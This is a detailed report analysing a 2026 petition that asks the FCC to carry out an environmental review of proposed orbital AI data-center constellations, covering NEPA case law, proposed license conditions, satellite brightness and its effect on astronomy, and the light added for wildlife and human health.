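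The petitioners' examples do not establish a duty either. Besides the solar study, they cited reviews of NASA's plan to bring back samples from Mars, new federal rules on genetically engineered organisms, a habitat restoration program, and energy corridors on federal land. In each case, an agency was studying its own plans, whereas the FCC had only received applications from four companies. The petitioners conceded in a footnote that the FCC "may not have a 'program'" for orbital data centers, but argued that the label mattered less than the content of the review.

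That difference is an old problem for challengers. *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA*, a 1975 commentary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, found that every earlier programmatic statement had involved a federal program whose existence the government admitted. It discussed a new case in which the government denied having any such program. The Sierra Club and other groups wanted one impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of Wyoming, Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled largely in their favor, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

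The petitioners rely mainly on the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* to argue for a joint review. According to the opinion on FindLaw, when several proposals with cumulative effects on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, "their environmental consequences must be considered together." The petitioners quoted this passage but left out the words "upon a region," and they did not mention that the Sierra Club lost.

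The Sierra Club lost for two reasons. First, the government had no plan for developing the region, only a national coal program and decisions about individual mines and leases. The Court thought that without a regional plan, nobody could predict how much mining there would be, so an impact statement would have nothing definite to analyze. Second, the Court rejected the Sierra Club's argument that the individual projects were so closely related that the government had to study them together anyway. The justices replied that deciding which projects belong in one study takes technical expertise, and that a court should overrule the agency only if its choice was arbitrary.

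The petitioners have better facts than the Sierra Club had. The coal region covered 90,000 square miles and had only 30 active or proposed mines, few of them within 50 miles of another. The government said the region's many water basins were independent, so a mine in one would not reduce the supply in another. The four satellite companies, by contrast, all asked for orbits between 700 and 850 km, and whatever their satellites released on re-entry would enter the same atmosphere. Each application also stated a maximum number of satellites, which gave the FCC something definite to study, even if the companies might never build that many.

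Other parts of *Kleppe* limit what the petitioners could demand. The Court wrote that an impact statement need not cover projects that are only being contemplated, which weakens the request to include Google's project if the company applied and the 50,000 mirrors that Reflect Orbital hoped to launch. The Court also gave no weight to the claim that all the coal projects would use similar methods, so the petitioners would need to show that the constellations' effects combine, not just that the satellites are similar.

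*Kleppe* also weakens the case for pausing every license. The justices wrote that an agency could approve one project if an adequate impact statement fully covered it, and then count that project's effects when it studied the rest. The FCC could therefore have written a statement on SpaceX's constellation alone and approved it before turning to the other three. But it had no statement for SpaceX or anyone else. If NEPA applies to satellite licenses, *Kleppe* offers little support for licensing a million satellites without any study. The case did not raise the question of whether NEPA applied, because the government accepted that it covered its coal decisions.

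*NEPA Off the Top* (1976), another commentary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, concluded soon after the ruling that the Court had undercut efforts to expand the use of programmatic statements. The petitioners cited several later decisions in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further, requiring one study for "connected," "cumulative" or "similar" projects. Those terms came from White House council regulations that the government has since withdrawn. The petitioners acknowledged the withdrawal but called the regulations "a useful guide." Ninth Circuit decisions also do not bind the Washington court that hears appeals over satellite licenses.

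The petitioners also weakened their own claim that a joint review was mandatory. They wrote that the FCC could assess alternatives in reviews of individual projects, although a joint study would be "more useful and efficient." That is a good reason for an agency to choose a joint study, but a court would need more than that to order one.

### The precedent of the cell towers

The petitioners' closest precedent also involved the FCC, the same exclusion and the same law firm. In August 2002, two conservation groups asked the agency for a programmatic impact statement on communications towers along the Gulf Coast, where migrating birds were flying into them. Environmental groups estimated that towers killed between 4 million and 50 million birds a year nationwide. The wireless and broadcasting industries called such figures exaggerated.

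The FCC had still not decided in April 2005, so the groups asked a court to force a decision. In 2006, five days after the judges heard that case, the FCC dismissed the request for a statement. It reasoned that the groups had not provided specific evidence of harm and that scientists disagreed about the effect on birds.

In the D.C. Circuit's *American Bird Conservancy, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), two of the three judges rejected both reasons. The FCC had demanded something close to proof, which its own "may" standard did not require. Disagreement among scientists over how many birds were dying was evidence that the effect might be significant. The judges told the FCC to complete at least an assessment before refusing to write a programmatic statement.

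This is the petitioners' best legal support, since it would have kept the FCC from dismissing their request just because the science of satellite pollution is unsettled. It also shows why they wanted a form of petition that required an answer. The bird groups had to sue to get even a refusal, and the ruling came five and a half years after their request.

But the judges did not order a programmatic impact statement, and the FCC never wrote one. Earthjustice's *Protecting Migratory Birds from the Proliferation of FCC Towers* credits the lawsuit with making the FCC consider birds before it approves new towers. That was a real change, but much less than the groups had asked for.

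The petitioners argued that their evidence was strong enough for the FCC to skip the assessment and go straight to a full environmental impact statement. The 2008 ruling offers little support for this, because the judges treated an assessment as a proper interim step for determining what NEPA required next. Under that precedent, the petitioners had a fair claim to an assessment of the satellites' combined effects but a much weaker claim to an immediate programmatic statement.

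The ruling also relied heavily on rules that the government could change. The judges cited White House council regulations that no longer exist, and their simplest reason for ruling against the FCC was that it had violated section 1.1307(c) of its own rules. They also said that waiting for scientific consensus conflicts with NEPA itself. That reasoning could still hold if the FCC's rules changed, but only where NEPA applies.

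Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented and would have dismissed the case as premature because the FCC was considering nationwide tower rules. The majority responded that an agency cannot avoid review of a final decision by opening a related proceeding. The same issue could have arisen in 2026, when the FCC was considering whether to remove satellites from NEPA while the petition was pending. Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote its *Seven County* decision on deference to agencies.

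The petitioners did not cite the same appeals court's 2024 ruling on Starlink, a case DarkSky lost. The omission is odd, because any FCC lawyer would know the case. In 2008 the court faulted the FCC for using scientific uncertainty as a reason to refuse a study, but in 2024 it let the agency give less weight to a report that stressed uncertainty. The petitioners needed to explain why the 2008 decision was the better guide, and they had a good argument because the Starlink case involved far fewer satellites.

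### The alternatives and conditions

The petitioners asked the FCC to consider a smaller deployment, from a handful of satellites to several hundred, as an alternative to the full constellations. They also proposed comparing higher, lower and differently tilted orbits, and changes to the satellites' design and the direction they face.

The petitioners suggested that the smaller deployment could provide "comparable services," which is hard to believe. A thousand of SpaceX's AI1 satellites would supply 120 megawatts of computing, while a million would supply 120 gigawatts. A few hundred satellites would make a useful trial but could not replace the constellation SpaceX wants. The petitioners more convincingly pointed out that no applicant had shown it needed tens of thousands of satellites, let alone a million, to meet projected demand.

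They also listed conditions that the FCC could attach to licenses:

- **Brightness:** satellites would have to be at magnitude 7 or fainter. Astronomers give fainter objects higher magnitudes, and the unaided eye can see to about magnitude 6 under a dark sky.
- **Removal:** operators would have to bring satellites out of orbit within two years of the end of their missions, instead of the current five.
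- **Licensing in stages:** the FCC would review the combined effects of each batch before it authorized the next.
- **Radio noise:** enforceable limits would apply to the unintended signals that computers in orbit give off.
- **Disposal:** the FCC would consider which disposal orbits reduce reflected light, pollution and danger to other satellites. Operators would also need plans to capture old satellites and guide them down safely, with the money set aside in advance.
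- **Financial responsibility:** operators would have to carry insurance or post a bond against collisions, so that they bore more of the cost of any debris.

Some of these measures conflict. Removing dead satellites sooner lowers the risk of collisions but does not reduce the metal released when they burn up. Moving them to higher orbits keeps that metal out of the atmosphere but leaves the satellites in space. This is a good reason to study the measures together, since a condition that solves one problem may worsen another.

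Licensing in stages is the petition's most practical proposal. SpaceX had already offered to deploy in phases, but it wanted permission for all one million satellites at the start. The petitioners wanted the FCC to decide again before each new batch. At the launch rates regulators had cleared, SpaceX could launch at most about 7,250 AI1 satellites a year, so a first license for that many would not have slowed it during the first year. Astronomers could measure the first batch's brightness almost immediately. Pollution from re-entries would be harder to judge, because satellites built to last five years would not start coming down in large numbers until long after the FCC had to decide on the next batch.

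The FCC could have imposed any of these conditions without an impact statement, because its power to protect the public interest lets it attach conditions to a license. The petitioners noted that when the FCC licensed the satellite company AST & Science in April 2026, it treated efforts to reduce light pollution as a point in the company's favor. A review would have given the FCC evidence for choosing among the conditions.

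### First reactions

The FCC did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Billionaires want data centers in space* (Hiar, 2026), which E&E News published the day after the filing. In March, SpaceX had opposed a review of its own application.

The technology press mostly treated the petition as a threat to the companies' schedules. *Environmental politics could reshape the future of orbital data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented environmental law as a possible cause of delay. The Register, excerpted in Slashdot's *Orbital Datacenter Plans Need an Environmental Review, FCC Told*, wrote that operators would face "a mountain of paperwork" if the FCC agreed. Many Slashdot readers argued instead about whether anyone could cool a data center in a vacuum, and some thought the environmentalists were fighting a project that would never happen.

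Lawyers at Morgan Lewis wrote in August that if the FCC required more review of very large systems, companies planning communications constellations, orbital factories or satellite repair services could face the same questions as those planning data centers.

On July 9, the day after the petition arrived, the FCC's Space Bureau approved Reflect Orbital's first mirror satellite. According to DarkSky (2026), the Bureau found that the project fell outside NEPA, although most of the more than 1,800 comments and replies opposed the project. The timing is weak evidence of how the FCC viewed the petition, since staff had probably finished most of their work before it arrived. But the approval did show that the Bureau was willing to license a satellite designed to light up the ground at night without first requiring an environmental study. In August the three petitioners asked the commissioners to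 reverse the decision, as PEER (2026) reported. American Bird Conservancy, which had won the tower case in 2008, joined them.

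## Satellite brightness and its effect on astronomy

Astronomers who have simulated the effect of a million data-center satellites on the night sky agree that telescopes would lose a significant share of their observations. They differ much more on how many satellites would be visible to the naked eye, because this depends on how strongly each one reflects sunlight toward the ground. SpaceX has not published enough about the satellites' design for outsiders to calculate that reliably.

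### What makes a satellite bright

People see a satellite when it is in sunlight and they are in darkness, mostly in the hours after sunset and before sunrise. Its brightness depends on how much sunlight hits it, where its surfaces reflect that light, and how far away it is.

Data-center satellites would catch a lot of sunlight because their computers need large solar panels. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) puts the panels of a current Starlink satellite, the V2 Mini, at about 105 square meters. SpaceX told the FCC that each data-center satellite would present about 800 square meters, counting panels and radiators, and later that it might use 1,500. Cowboy Space gave 3,870 square meters for its own. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) collected the data-center figures from the companies' filings.

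A matte or white surface scatters sunlight in every direction, so the satellite looks moderately bright from a wide area. A smooth surface, such as the front of a solar panel, reflects light mostly in one direction, like a mirror. Anyone in the beam sees a brief flash, but the satellite looks much dimmer from outside it.

A satellite twice as far away looks a quarter as bright, but a higher satellite also stays in sunlight longer after the ground below has gone dark. Astronomers ask operators to stay below 600 km because lower satellites, though somewhat brighter, leave the middle of the night darker. SpaceX's license allows altitudes up to 1,002 km.

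### The magnitude scale and the limit of 7

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a lower number means a brighter object. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5, and Δm magnitudes is a factor of 10^(0.4 × Δm). *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) reports that AST SpaceMobile's phone-service satellites have a magnitude of about 3.1 when scaled to a distance of 550 km. Astronomers recommend a limit of magnitude 7. The satellites are 3.9 magnitudes brighter than that, which is a factor of about 36 (10^(0.4 × 3.9)).

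The International Astronomical Union, the worldwide body of professional astronomers, set that limit. It asks operators to keep satellites fainter than magnitude 7 at altitudes up to 550 km. Higher satellites cross a telescope's view more slowly and leave more light on each pixel, so their limit is 7 + 2.5 log₁₀(altitude/550 km), or about 7.6 at 1,000 km.

There are two reasons for the number 7. It is roughly the faintest magnitude a person can see under a perfect sky, and about the brightness at which a satellite overloads the camera of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new telescope in Chile that repeatedly photographs the whole southern sky. An overloaded detector disturbs the electronics around it, which add false "ghost" trails beside the satellite's real one. Hainaut calls the match between the two thresholds "a welcome coincidence."

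Satellites that meet the limit can still harm astronomy. In its March reply to SpaceX, the American Astronomical Society (2026) wrote that astronomers chose the limit for a modest number of objects, and that it does not account for the effect of hundreds of thousands.

### How long the satellites stay in view

A satellite directly overhead at altitude h stays in sunlight until the Sun is an angle α below the horizon, where cos α = R/(R + h) and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. At 500 km, near where most Starlink satellites fly, α is 22 degrees, and the Earth takes about an hour and a half to turn that far. At 1,000 km, α is 30 degrees, which takes two hours. Away from the equator the Sun sets at a slant, so both times are longer.

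About half of SpaceX's proposed satellites would fly in orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator. Those near the top of the altitude range would be sunlit for about half an hour longer than Starlink satellites both after dusk and before dawn.

The other half would form a ring along the line between day and night, which passes high overhead at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. After sunset, the Earth's rotation carries an observer away from the ring, and it sinks toward the western horizon. Marcy used the same triangle to show that a ring at 500 km sets after about 90 minutes. A ring at 1,000 km would take two hours. So in most inhabited places the ring would not stay in view all night, even though it would always be in sunlight. In winter, however, when it is already dark at 6 p.m., the ring would cross a dark sky.

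The difference from Starlink is much greater near the poles. Boley and colleagues found that poleward of about 60 degrees latitude, part of the ring would stay above the horizon all through the winter night, long after the Earth's shadow had covered any Starlink satellites overhead. Arctic communities and Antarctic research stations would have the ring in their sky during every hour of darkness.

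Around the solstices, the ring would have gaps where satellites pass through the Earth's shadow, which would help astronomers slightly. A Sun-synchronous orbit avoids the shadow all year only above about 1,400 km, and all of SpaceX's satellites would fly lower.

### What people would see

The American Astronomical Society simulated SpaceX's constellation for its objection to the license. It found that tens of thousands of sunlit satellites would be above the horizon everywhere on Earth, for much of the night and most of the year. Whether people could see them would depend partly on their size, which SpaceX had not yet given the FCC, so the society used Starlink as a guide. Because Starlinks already account for most of the satellites that people notice, and data centers would probably be larger, it concluded that casual observers would see tens of thousands of moving objects.

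Boley and colleagues had SpaceX's figure of 800 square meters and could estimate the brightness. They treated each satellite as a matte sphere that reflects 20 percent of the light falling on it. Its magnitude is then

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2ζ/3π²)((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)] + 5 log₁₀ R + kχ

Here −26.77 is the Sun's magnitude, ζ is the area times the reflectivity (160 square meters), φ is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, R is now the distance to the satellite in meters, and kχ is the dimming by the atmosphere. For a satellite 700 km overhead at sunset, φ is 90 degrees and the sum is −26.77 − 2.59 + 29.23 + 0.15, or about magnitude 0, a brightness that only a few stars reach.

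With these assumptions, the sky at 30 degrees latitude would contain about 98,000 SpaceX satellites brighter than magnitude 5 at 6 p.m. in midwinter, compared with about 500 stars that bright. Blue Origin's constellation would add about 7,000. The SpaceX count is based on the orbits in the company's updated filing, which add up to nearly 1.2 million satellites, a fifth more than the license allows.

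Boley and colleagues acknowledge that the sphere is a reference point, not a forecast. For a Starlink V2 Mini with 105 square meters of panels, 550 km overhead, the same formula gives a magnitude of about 1.7. Marcy reports actual magnitudes of 6 to 7.5, between 50 and 200 times dimmer. Starlink's panels don't scatter light like a sphere, and SpaceX has worked to darken the satellites.

Scaling up from Starlink satellites is therefore safer. A satellite with 800 square meters has 7.6 times the area of the V2 Mini's panels, which makes it 2.2 magnitudes brighter, and flying at 700 km instead of 550 km makes it half a magnitude fainter. If SpaceX dimmed its data centers as effectively as it has dimmed Starlink, they would have magnitudes of roughly 4 to 6 overhead. They would be fainter toward the horizon, where most of them would be at any moment, because they would be farther away.

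Hainaut's result fits this better. He found that if the satellites were a magnitude or two brighter than the limit, nearly 2,000 would be visible to the naked eye about an hour after sunset, compared with a few thousand stars. The Royal Astronomical Society in Britain also speaks of thousands, according to Astronomy's *New satellite constellations could ruin the night sky, astronomers warn*. It is therefore reasonable to expect thousands of visible satellites from the full constellation. Tens of thousands would probably be visible only if SpaceX dimmed them less effectively than it has dimmed Starlink. Even thousands would change how the sky looks. *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026), which analyzes 32 million brightness measurements that one observatory made in 2025, concludes that with a million satellites people "may notice satellites more than stars."

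Some more dramatic forecasts assume satellites much larger than SpaceX's. Marcy predicts objects that would look brighter than Venus and almost as wide as the Moon, but assumes solar arrays four kilometers on each side. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) warns that moonlight alone could keep data centers at about magnitude 5.3 all night, assuming 16 square kilometers of panels. SpaceX's satellites would have one twenty-thousandth of that area, so the Moon would light them only to about magnitude 16, which is too faint to see by eye but easy for a large telescope to detect.

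### What telescopes would lose

A satellite that crosses a telescope's view during an exposure leaves a bright trail, and astronomers have to discard the pixels under it. Hainaut, who works at the European Southern Observatory, calculated the average density of sunlit satellites across the sky, then used it to work out how many trails would cross each image. He assumed each trail would spoil a strip 5 arcseconds wide, about a quarter of one percent of the Moon's width.

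His first test case was a conventional camera on the Very Large Telescope in Chile, taking five-minute exposures of a small patch of sky. With a million satellites at magnitude 7, the average exposure would lose 6 to 15 percent of its pixels about an hour after full night begins, and up to 28 percent in the most crowded directions. For comparison, the observatory loses about 10 percent of its time to bad weather and less than 3 percent to equipment failures. Pixel losses from the satellites would stay above 1 percent all night in summer, and for all but two to four hours of the night in other seasons.

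For Rubin's camera, brightness matters far more, because satellites brighter than the limit cause ghost trails. The first figure in each cell below is for a telescope pointing straight up, and the second is for one pointing 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side. A loss above 100 percent means satellites would spoil the average pixel more than once.

| Magnitude at 550 km | Rubin pixels lost | Sky brightening from unresolved satellites | Sky brightening from scattered light |
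|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% to 3% | 0.6% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 6 | 39% to 162% | 1.5% to 3.8% | 0.3% to 0.4% |
| 5 | 1,160% to 1,950% | 3.7% to 9.5% | 0.7% to 0.9% |

The last two columns describe a different problem, background glow. Satellites too faint for an instrument to record as trails still add a glow to its images. This mainly affects spectrographs, which split light into its colors. The atmosphere also scatters some light from every satellite across the whole sky. Astronomers can't remove this glow by discarding pixels, and they need longer exposures to see faint objects through it. At the best observatory sites, light pollution is below 1 percent of the natural sky's brightness.

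Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) published the newest estimates for Rubin in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*. They simulated 998,240 satellites in the orbits that SpaceX had described over a year of the observatory's planned exposures, and modeled the light from each satellite's body, panels and radiators. About 20 percent of exposures over the year would contain at least one sunlit satellite, rising to 80 percent on the worst nights. Although 82 percent of all exposures would lose no pixels, those near twilight, a quarter of the total, would typically lose 5 to 10 percent, and a few would lose more than 90 percent.

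This result is milder than Hainaut's for satellites of similar brightness, partly because he examined one bad hour of the night while Jangid and colleagues averaged over a year. They also discarded a strip around most bright trails, whereas Hainaut counted damage spreading to neighboring detectors.

Some observations would suffer more than average. Astronomers search for asteroids near the Sun's direction during twilight, when the satellites are brightest and most numerous, and Rubin typically needs six sightings to confirm a new object in the solar system. A stellar flare that lasts an hour may appear in only one image, and if a satellite trail covers it, the flare will go undetected.

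The two studies reached very different estimates of sky brightness. Jangid and colleagues found that the constellation could make the moonless sky near twilight more than ten times brighter, while Hainaut's highest estimate is an increase of under 10 percent. Jangid and colleagues looked closer to twilight and kept half of the satellites concentrated in the ring, while Hainaut spread them over ordinary orbits to simplify the calculation. Their satellites also flash at magnitude 2 to 4, while Hainaut assumed a steady magnitude of 5 to 7. The natural sky gives off about as much light per square degree as one star of magnitude 4.2, so three satellites of magnitude 3 in each square degree would be enough to produce the tenfold increase. A dense ring of flashing satellites could reach that brightness, but satellites at Hainaut's steady magnitudes could not. Neither figure is a safe basis for a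 decision until someone knows how often the real satellites would flash.

A smaller constellation would not reduce losses in proportion to its size. Jangid and colleagues found that with a tenth of the satellites, the average twilight loss falls only from 6.9 to 2.3 percent, because one very bright trail can ruin an image by itself. Hainaut calculated that satellites at magnitude 7 would cause smaller losses than equipment failures do, as long as all operators together had fewer than about 100,000 in orbit. Rubin would lose 30 percent of its data to just 20,000 satellites at magnitude 6. The 22,000 to 36,000 satellites that SpaceX could sustain under its present launch permits would therefore be manageable if they met the brightness limit, but very damaging to Rubin if they were one magnitude too bright.

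Observatories can try to point their telescopes away from satellites, but this can reduce observing time. According to *Crowded Orbits, Fading Skies* (Sathiaseelan, 2026), in one simulation of about 40,000 satellites, Rubin could halve the number of images with trails by giving up about 10 percent of its observing time. Jangid and colleagues consider avoidance practical for at most a few thousand bright satellites. They suggest pointing Rubin east in the evening and west in the morning, away from the satellites, but they have not tested how this would affect its science.

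### Telescopes in orbit

Space telescopes in low orbits have the same problem, since many satellites fly above them. In a 2023 study of two decades of images from the Hubble Space Telescope, 2.7 percent contained a satellite trail, and the share was growing. In December 2025, Borlaff, Marcum and Howell published a simulation in *Nature* of the constellations that companies had planned by that year. Sathiaseelan reports that trails would cross 39.6 percent of Hubble's images and up to 96 percent of those from three newer telescopes: NASA's SPHEREx, China's Xuntian and Europe's planned ARRAKIHS.

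Sathiaseelan gives the assumed fleet as around 56,000 satellites, apparently a slip for 560,000. If so, the study assumed a little over half as many satellites as SpaceX alone requested the following month. The study's suggested remedy was to fly constellations lower than the telescopes. SpaceX's satellites would instead fly at or above Hubble's altitude of roughly 500 km, the bottom of the range in the company's license.

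### Infrared and radio interference

Satellites in the Earth's shadow can't be seen in visible light, but they still glow in infrared because they are warm. At the 48 to 109 °C that AI1's radiators would need, the glow is strongest at wavelengths of about 8 to 9 micrometers, close to or within a band that passes through the atmosphere and is used by ground telescopes. The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that the satellites would make infrared observation "nearly impossible." It did not support this with a calculation, and none of the simulations above covers infrared. The underlying concern is sound, though, because a coating that stopped a radiator from glowing would also stop it from cooling the chips. SpaceX responded by promising to establish infrared guidelines.

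Satellites interfere with radio telescopes through the signals they transmit deliberately and the noise their electronics leak. In a January filing, the American Astronomical Society (2026) cited a 2023 study in which LOFAR, a European radio telescope, picked up unintended emissions from Starlink satellites between 110 and 188 megahertz, far below the frequencies that Starlink uses to communicate. It is unknown whether a satellite full of AI chips would leak more. SpaceX argues that its radio transmissions would be limited because lasers would carry most of the data. The society replied that the company had not said how many satellites might transmit at once or for how long, or given any figures on unintended emissions.

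### What operators can do about brightness

SpaceX has more experience dimming satellites than any other operator. It has used less reflective materials on Starlink and tilted the solar panels away from the Earth, according to *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, an article on Space.com. It also puts a mirror film on the side that faces the ground, which reflects sunlight past the Earth into space instead of scattering it in all directions. Hainaut reports that an early version of the film reflected 100,000 times as much light as it scattered, and that a later version reflected 10 million times as much.

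These steps made newer Starlinks dimmer, but Space.com reports that they are still slightly brighter than the recommended limit. This is consistent with Marcy's range of magnitude 6 to 7.5 for the V2 Mini. SpaceX told the FCC that Starlink had reached magnitude 7. The American Astronomical Society disputed this, citing 2025 measurements in which most of SpaceX's satellites were too bright.

The FCC has also required satellite operators to sign coordination agreements with the National Science Foundation, which funds many US observatories. The American Astronomical Society's *The Reflect Orbital Application Does Not Serve the Public Interest* (2026) calls this cooperation successful, so the society's objection to data centers does not come from opposition to satellites in general.

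SpaceX promised new dimming techniques for its data centers and said it was refining computer models that predict how bright a satellite looks from the ground. It had not published the models' results when the society replied. DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility noted that Starcloud's application refers to "established brightness mitigation measures" without naming any.

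The angle of the solar panels could matter more than any coating. After sunset, observers are on the night side of the ring, so they would see only the dark back of a panel that faced the Sun exactly, though the rest of the satellite would still scatter some light. But Jangid and colleagues assumed that SpaceX would tilt the panels 20 degrees from the Sun toward the ground, which they describe as common practice because it leaves spare power for when the panels age. That tilt exposes the lit side and helps produce the flashes. They also assumed 400 kilowatts of solar power per satellite, which implies about 1,700 square meters of panels, more than twice the 800 that SpaceX first gave for panels and radiators together. Smaller panels that faced the Sun exactly might make the ring much dimmer than they predict, but would help less with the satellites in 30-degree orbits, because observers would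 see the lit side of many of them.

Satellites must also be under control to stay dim. Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the satellites would be on their way up or down at any time, when they may not be able to hold the dimmest position. About 1 percent of Starlinks have failed in orbit. The same failure rate among a million data centers would leave 10,000 dead satellites, some of them tumbling and flashing unpredictably until they fell.

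SpaceX's final design will therefore determine how many satellites people see, how often they flash, how badly they affect Rubin's observations and how much they brighten the sky. It would make little difference to the trails on conventional cameras, because in a five-minute exposure the Very Large Telescope can detect objects some 400,000 times fainter than the trail of the faintest low-orbit satellite that Hainaut simulated. The losses of 6 to 15 percent come from a million satellites that all meet the brightness limit, and the only reliable way to reduce those losses is to launch fewer satellites.

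## Effects of a brighter night on wildlife, health and culture

In the July petition, DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility claimed that data-center satellites could harm living things as well as astronomy. They cited research linking artificial light at night to disrupted bird migration and breeding, insect declines, reduced plant growth, poor sleep and possibly cancer. They also warned of harm to Indigenous star navigation and to towns that depend on dark-sky tourism.

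Most of the biological research they cited concerns lamps on the ground, which are far brighter than the glow that satellites would add to the sky. This difference matters less for the claims about navigation and the appearance of the sky, because a satellite can change what people and animals see without adding much light.

### The grassland experiment

The petitioners wrote that artificial light at night reduces plant diversity by as much as 43 percent and growth by as much as 33 percent. Both figures come from an indoor experiment in Germany, described in *Artificial light at night decreases plant diversity and performance* (Bucher, Uhde and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sowed 16 grassland species in 12 chambers, each with about 1.5 square meters of soil. They lit some chambers at night at nine strengths, from 0.0087 to 30.3 lux (a measure of how much light falls on a surface), and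 left others without added light. Every chamber also had a simulated moon that peaked at 0.11 lux.

The 43 and 33 percent reductions occurred at 30.3 lux, as bright as the pavement directly under a streetlight. The first figure is for the Shannon index, which combines the number of species with how evenly they share the growth. The number of species did not change significantly. In a second harvest six weeks later, diversity still fell as the light increased, but total growth barely changed. Bucher and colleagues noted that their daytime lamps were weaker than full sunlight, which may have made the plants more sensitive to light at night.

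The petitioners reported the numbers accurately but did not mention the streetlight. The experiment also could not have detected an effect from light as faint as satellite glow. Equipment in the building gave off 0.0014 lux, so even the chambers without added light were more than twice as bright as open ground under a natural moonless sky.

Other studies have the same limitation. The petitioners' source on the little brown bat tested LED lighting, and their source on Hawaiian seabirds concerned artificial lights that endanger fledglings. *Long‐term effects of artificial nighttime lighting and trophic complexity on plant biomass* (Anic, Gaston and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that simulated street lighting over grassland plots for five years. *Impact of artificial light at night on diurnal plant-pollinator interactions* (Giavi, Fontaine and Knop, 2021) found that commercial street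 lamps changed which plants insects visited the next day, though the direction of the change depended on the plant. These studies are good evidence that outdoor lighting affects ecosystems, but they provide little evidence about satellites.

### How much light satellites would add

DarkSky's director, Ruskin Hartley, has said that satellites already make the night sky about 10 percent brighter, NDTV reported. The figure comes from a model, not a measurement, and it includes debris. Kocifaj, Kundracik and colleagues (2021), in *The proliferation of space objects is a rapidly increasing source*, started with 1990s estimates of how many objects of each size were in orbit, from a thousandth of a millimeter to 10 meters across. They treated each object as a sphere that reflects half the sunlight falling on it. They then multiplied the result by 4.5, because the number of known objects had grown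 by that factor since the late 1990s.

This gave a glow of 16 to 21 microcandelas per square meter, compared with about 200 for the natural sky. They called the estimate preliminary and expected the glow to approach 25 by 2030. In their size distribution, objects less than 10 cm across produce about two-thirds of the light. The result therefore depends mostly on small debris, and on the assumption that this debris multiplied as fast as the larger objects that radar and telescopes can track.

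Observations from 2025 allow a rough check of the 10 percent estimate. In *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy*, Mallama, Karpov and Cole counted how often satellites, rockets and debris of each brightness appeared in a known area of sky. Together, the objects brighter than magnitude 10 in their counts add only about 0.04 percent to the natural sky's brightness. Their telescope missed the smallest debris, so the estimate could still be right, but only if objects too faint for the telescope to record supply nearly all of the glow.

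Hainaut estimates that the added glow from a million data centers would range from 0.6 percent if the satellites are at magnitude 7 to 9.5 percent if they are at magnitude 5. Multiplying the light in the 2025 counts by 100, to represent a million satellites, gives about 4 percent, which is within that range.

Converting these percentages into lux allows comparison with the biological studies. A sky of uniform luminance L produces an illuminance of E = πL on level ground. Hainaut's value for the natural dark sky, 174 microcandelas per square meter, therefore gives about 0.0005 lux. Individual stars add a little more.

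| Light | Lux at the ground | Compared with a natural moonless sky |
|---|---|---|
| Added by a million satellites, magnitude 7 to 5 (Hainaut) | 0.000003 to 0.00005 | 0.6% to 10% |
| Added by all objects in orbit in 2021 (Kocifaj and colleagues) | 0.00005 to 0.00007 | 9% to 12% |
| Natural moonless sky | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Sky ten times brighter than natural | 0.005 | 10 times |
| Half moon | up to 0.02 | about 40 times |
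| Brightest simulated moon in the grassland experiment | 0.11 | about 200 times |
| Lowest calculated threshold for human melatonin | 1.5 to 9 | 2,700 to 16,000 times |
| Brightest lamp in the grassland experiment | 30 | 55,000 times |

The fourth row applies Jangid and colleagues' much higher estimate for the sky near twilight to the whole sky.

### Sleep and cancer

Light at night affects sleep partly by suppressing melatonin, a hormone the body releases in darkness. *Light Modulation of Human Clocks, Wake, and Sleep* reviews experiments that measured how much light this takes. Zeitzer and colleagues exposed people to light for six and a half hours and saw no measurable suppression below about 30 lux. Prayag and colleagues later calculated a lower threshold, between 1.5 and 9 lux depending on the color of the light.

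Even 1.5 lux is about 30,000 times the light that the satellites would add in Hainaut's brighter case, and 300 times the light from a sky ten times brighter than natural. Some people may be more sensitive than these averages. In *The Mixed Blessing of Phosphor-Based White LEDs*, one researcher, Brainard, points to experiments in which less than 1 lux suppressed melatonin, while another, Neitz, doubts that light pollution is bright enough to affect the body clock. But even a threshold of 0.1 lux would be 2,000 times the light that the satellites would add in Hainaut's brighter case.

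The petitioners' cancer claim fails for the same reason. They cited associations between light at night and breast and prostate cancer, and a United Nations report that found "strong evidence" that chronic exposure raises the risk of cancer, diabetes, obesity and heart disease. These links may be real for lamps and screens, but they are no reason to expect disease from light far too weak to affect melatonin, especially since most people sleep indoors.

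Sleep researchers have nevertheless objected to SpaceX's plan. According to Northwestern University (2026), several of its scientists and physicians raised concerns about SpaceX's satellites and about Reflect Orbital's mirrors, which could light parts of the ground as brightly as day. The presidents of the World Sleep Society and several other organizations signed a letter warning that disrupting the body clock has serious health consequences. The warning is reasonable for the mirrors, but light from the data centers would be too weak to disrupt the body clock.

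### Wildlife in dim light

Many animals respond to much less light than people do. *Influence of artificially induced light pollution on the hormone system*, a study of perch and roach, collects several examples. Common bream can find prey at 0.005 lux and perch can catch it at 0.02 lux, about the light of a half moon. Young eels avoid light of 0.07 lux or less. In tench, a one-hour pulse of 0.3 lux in the middle of the night lowered melatonin to its daytime level.

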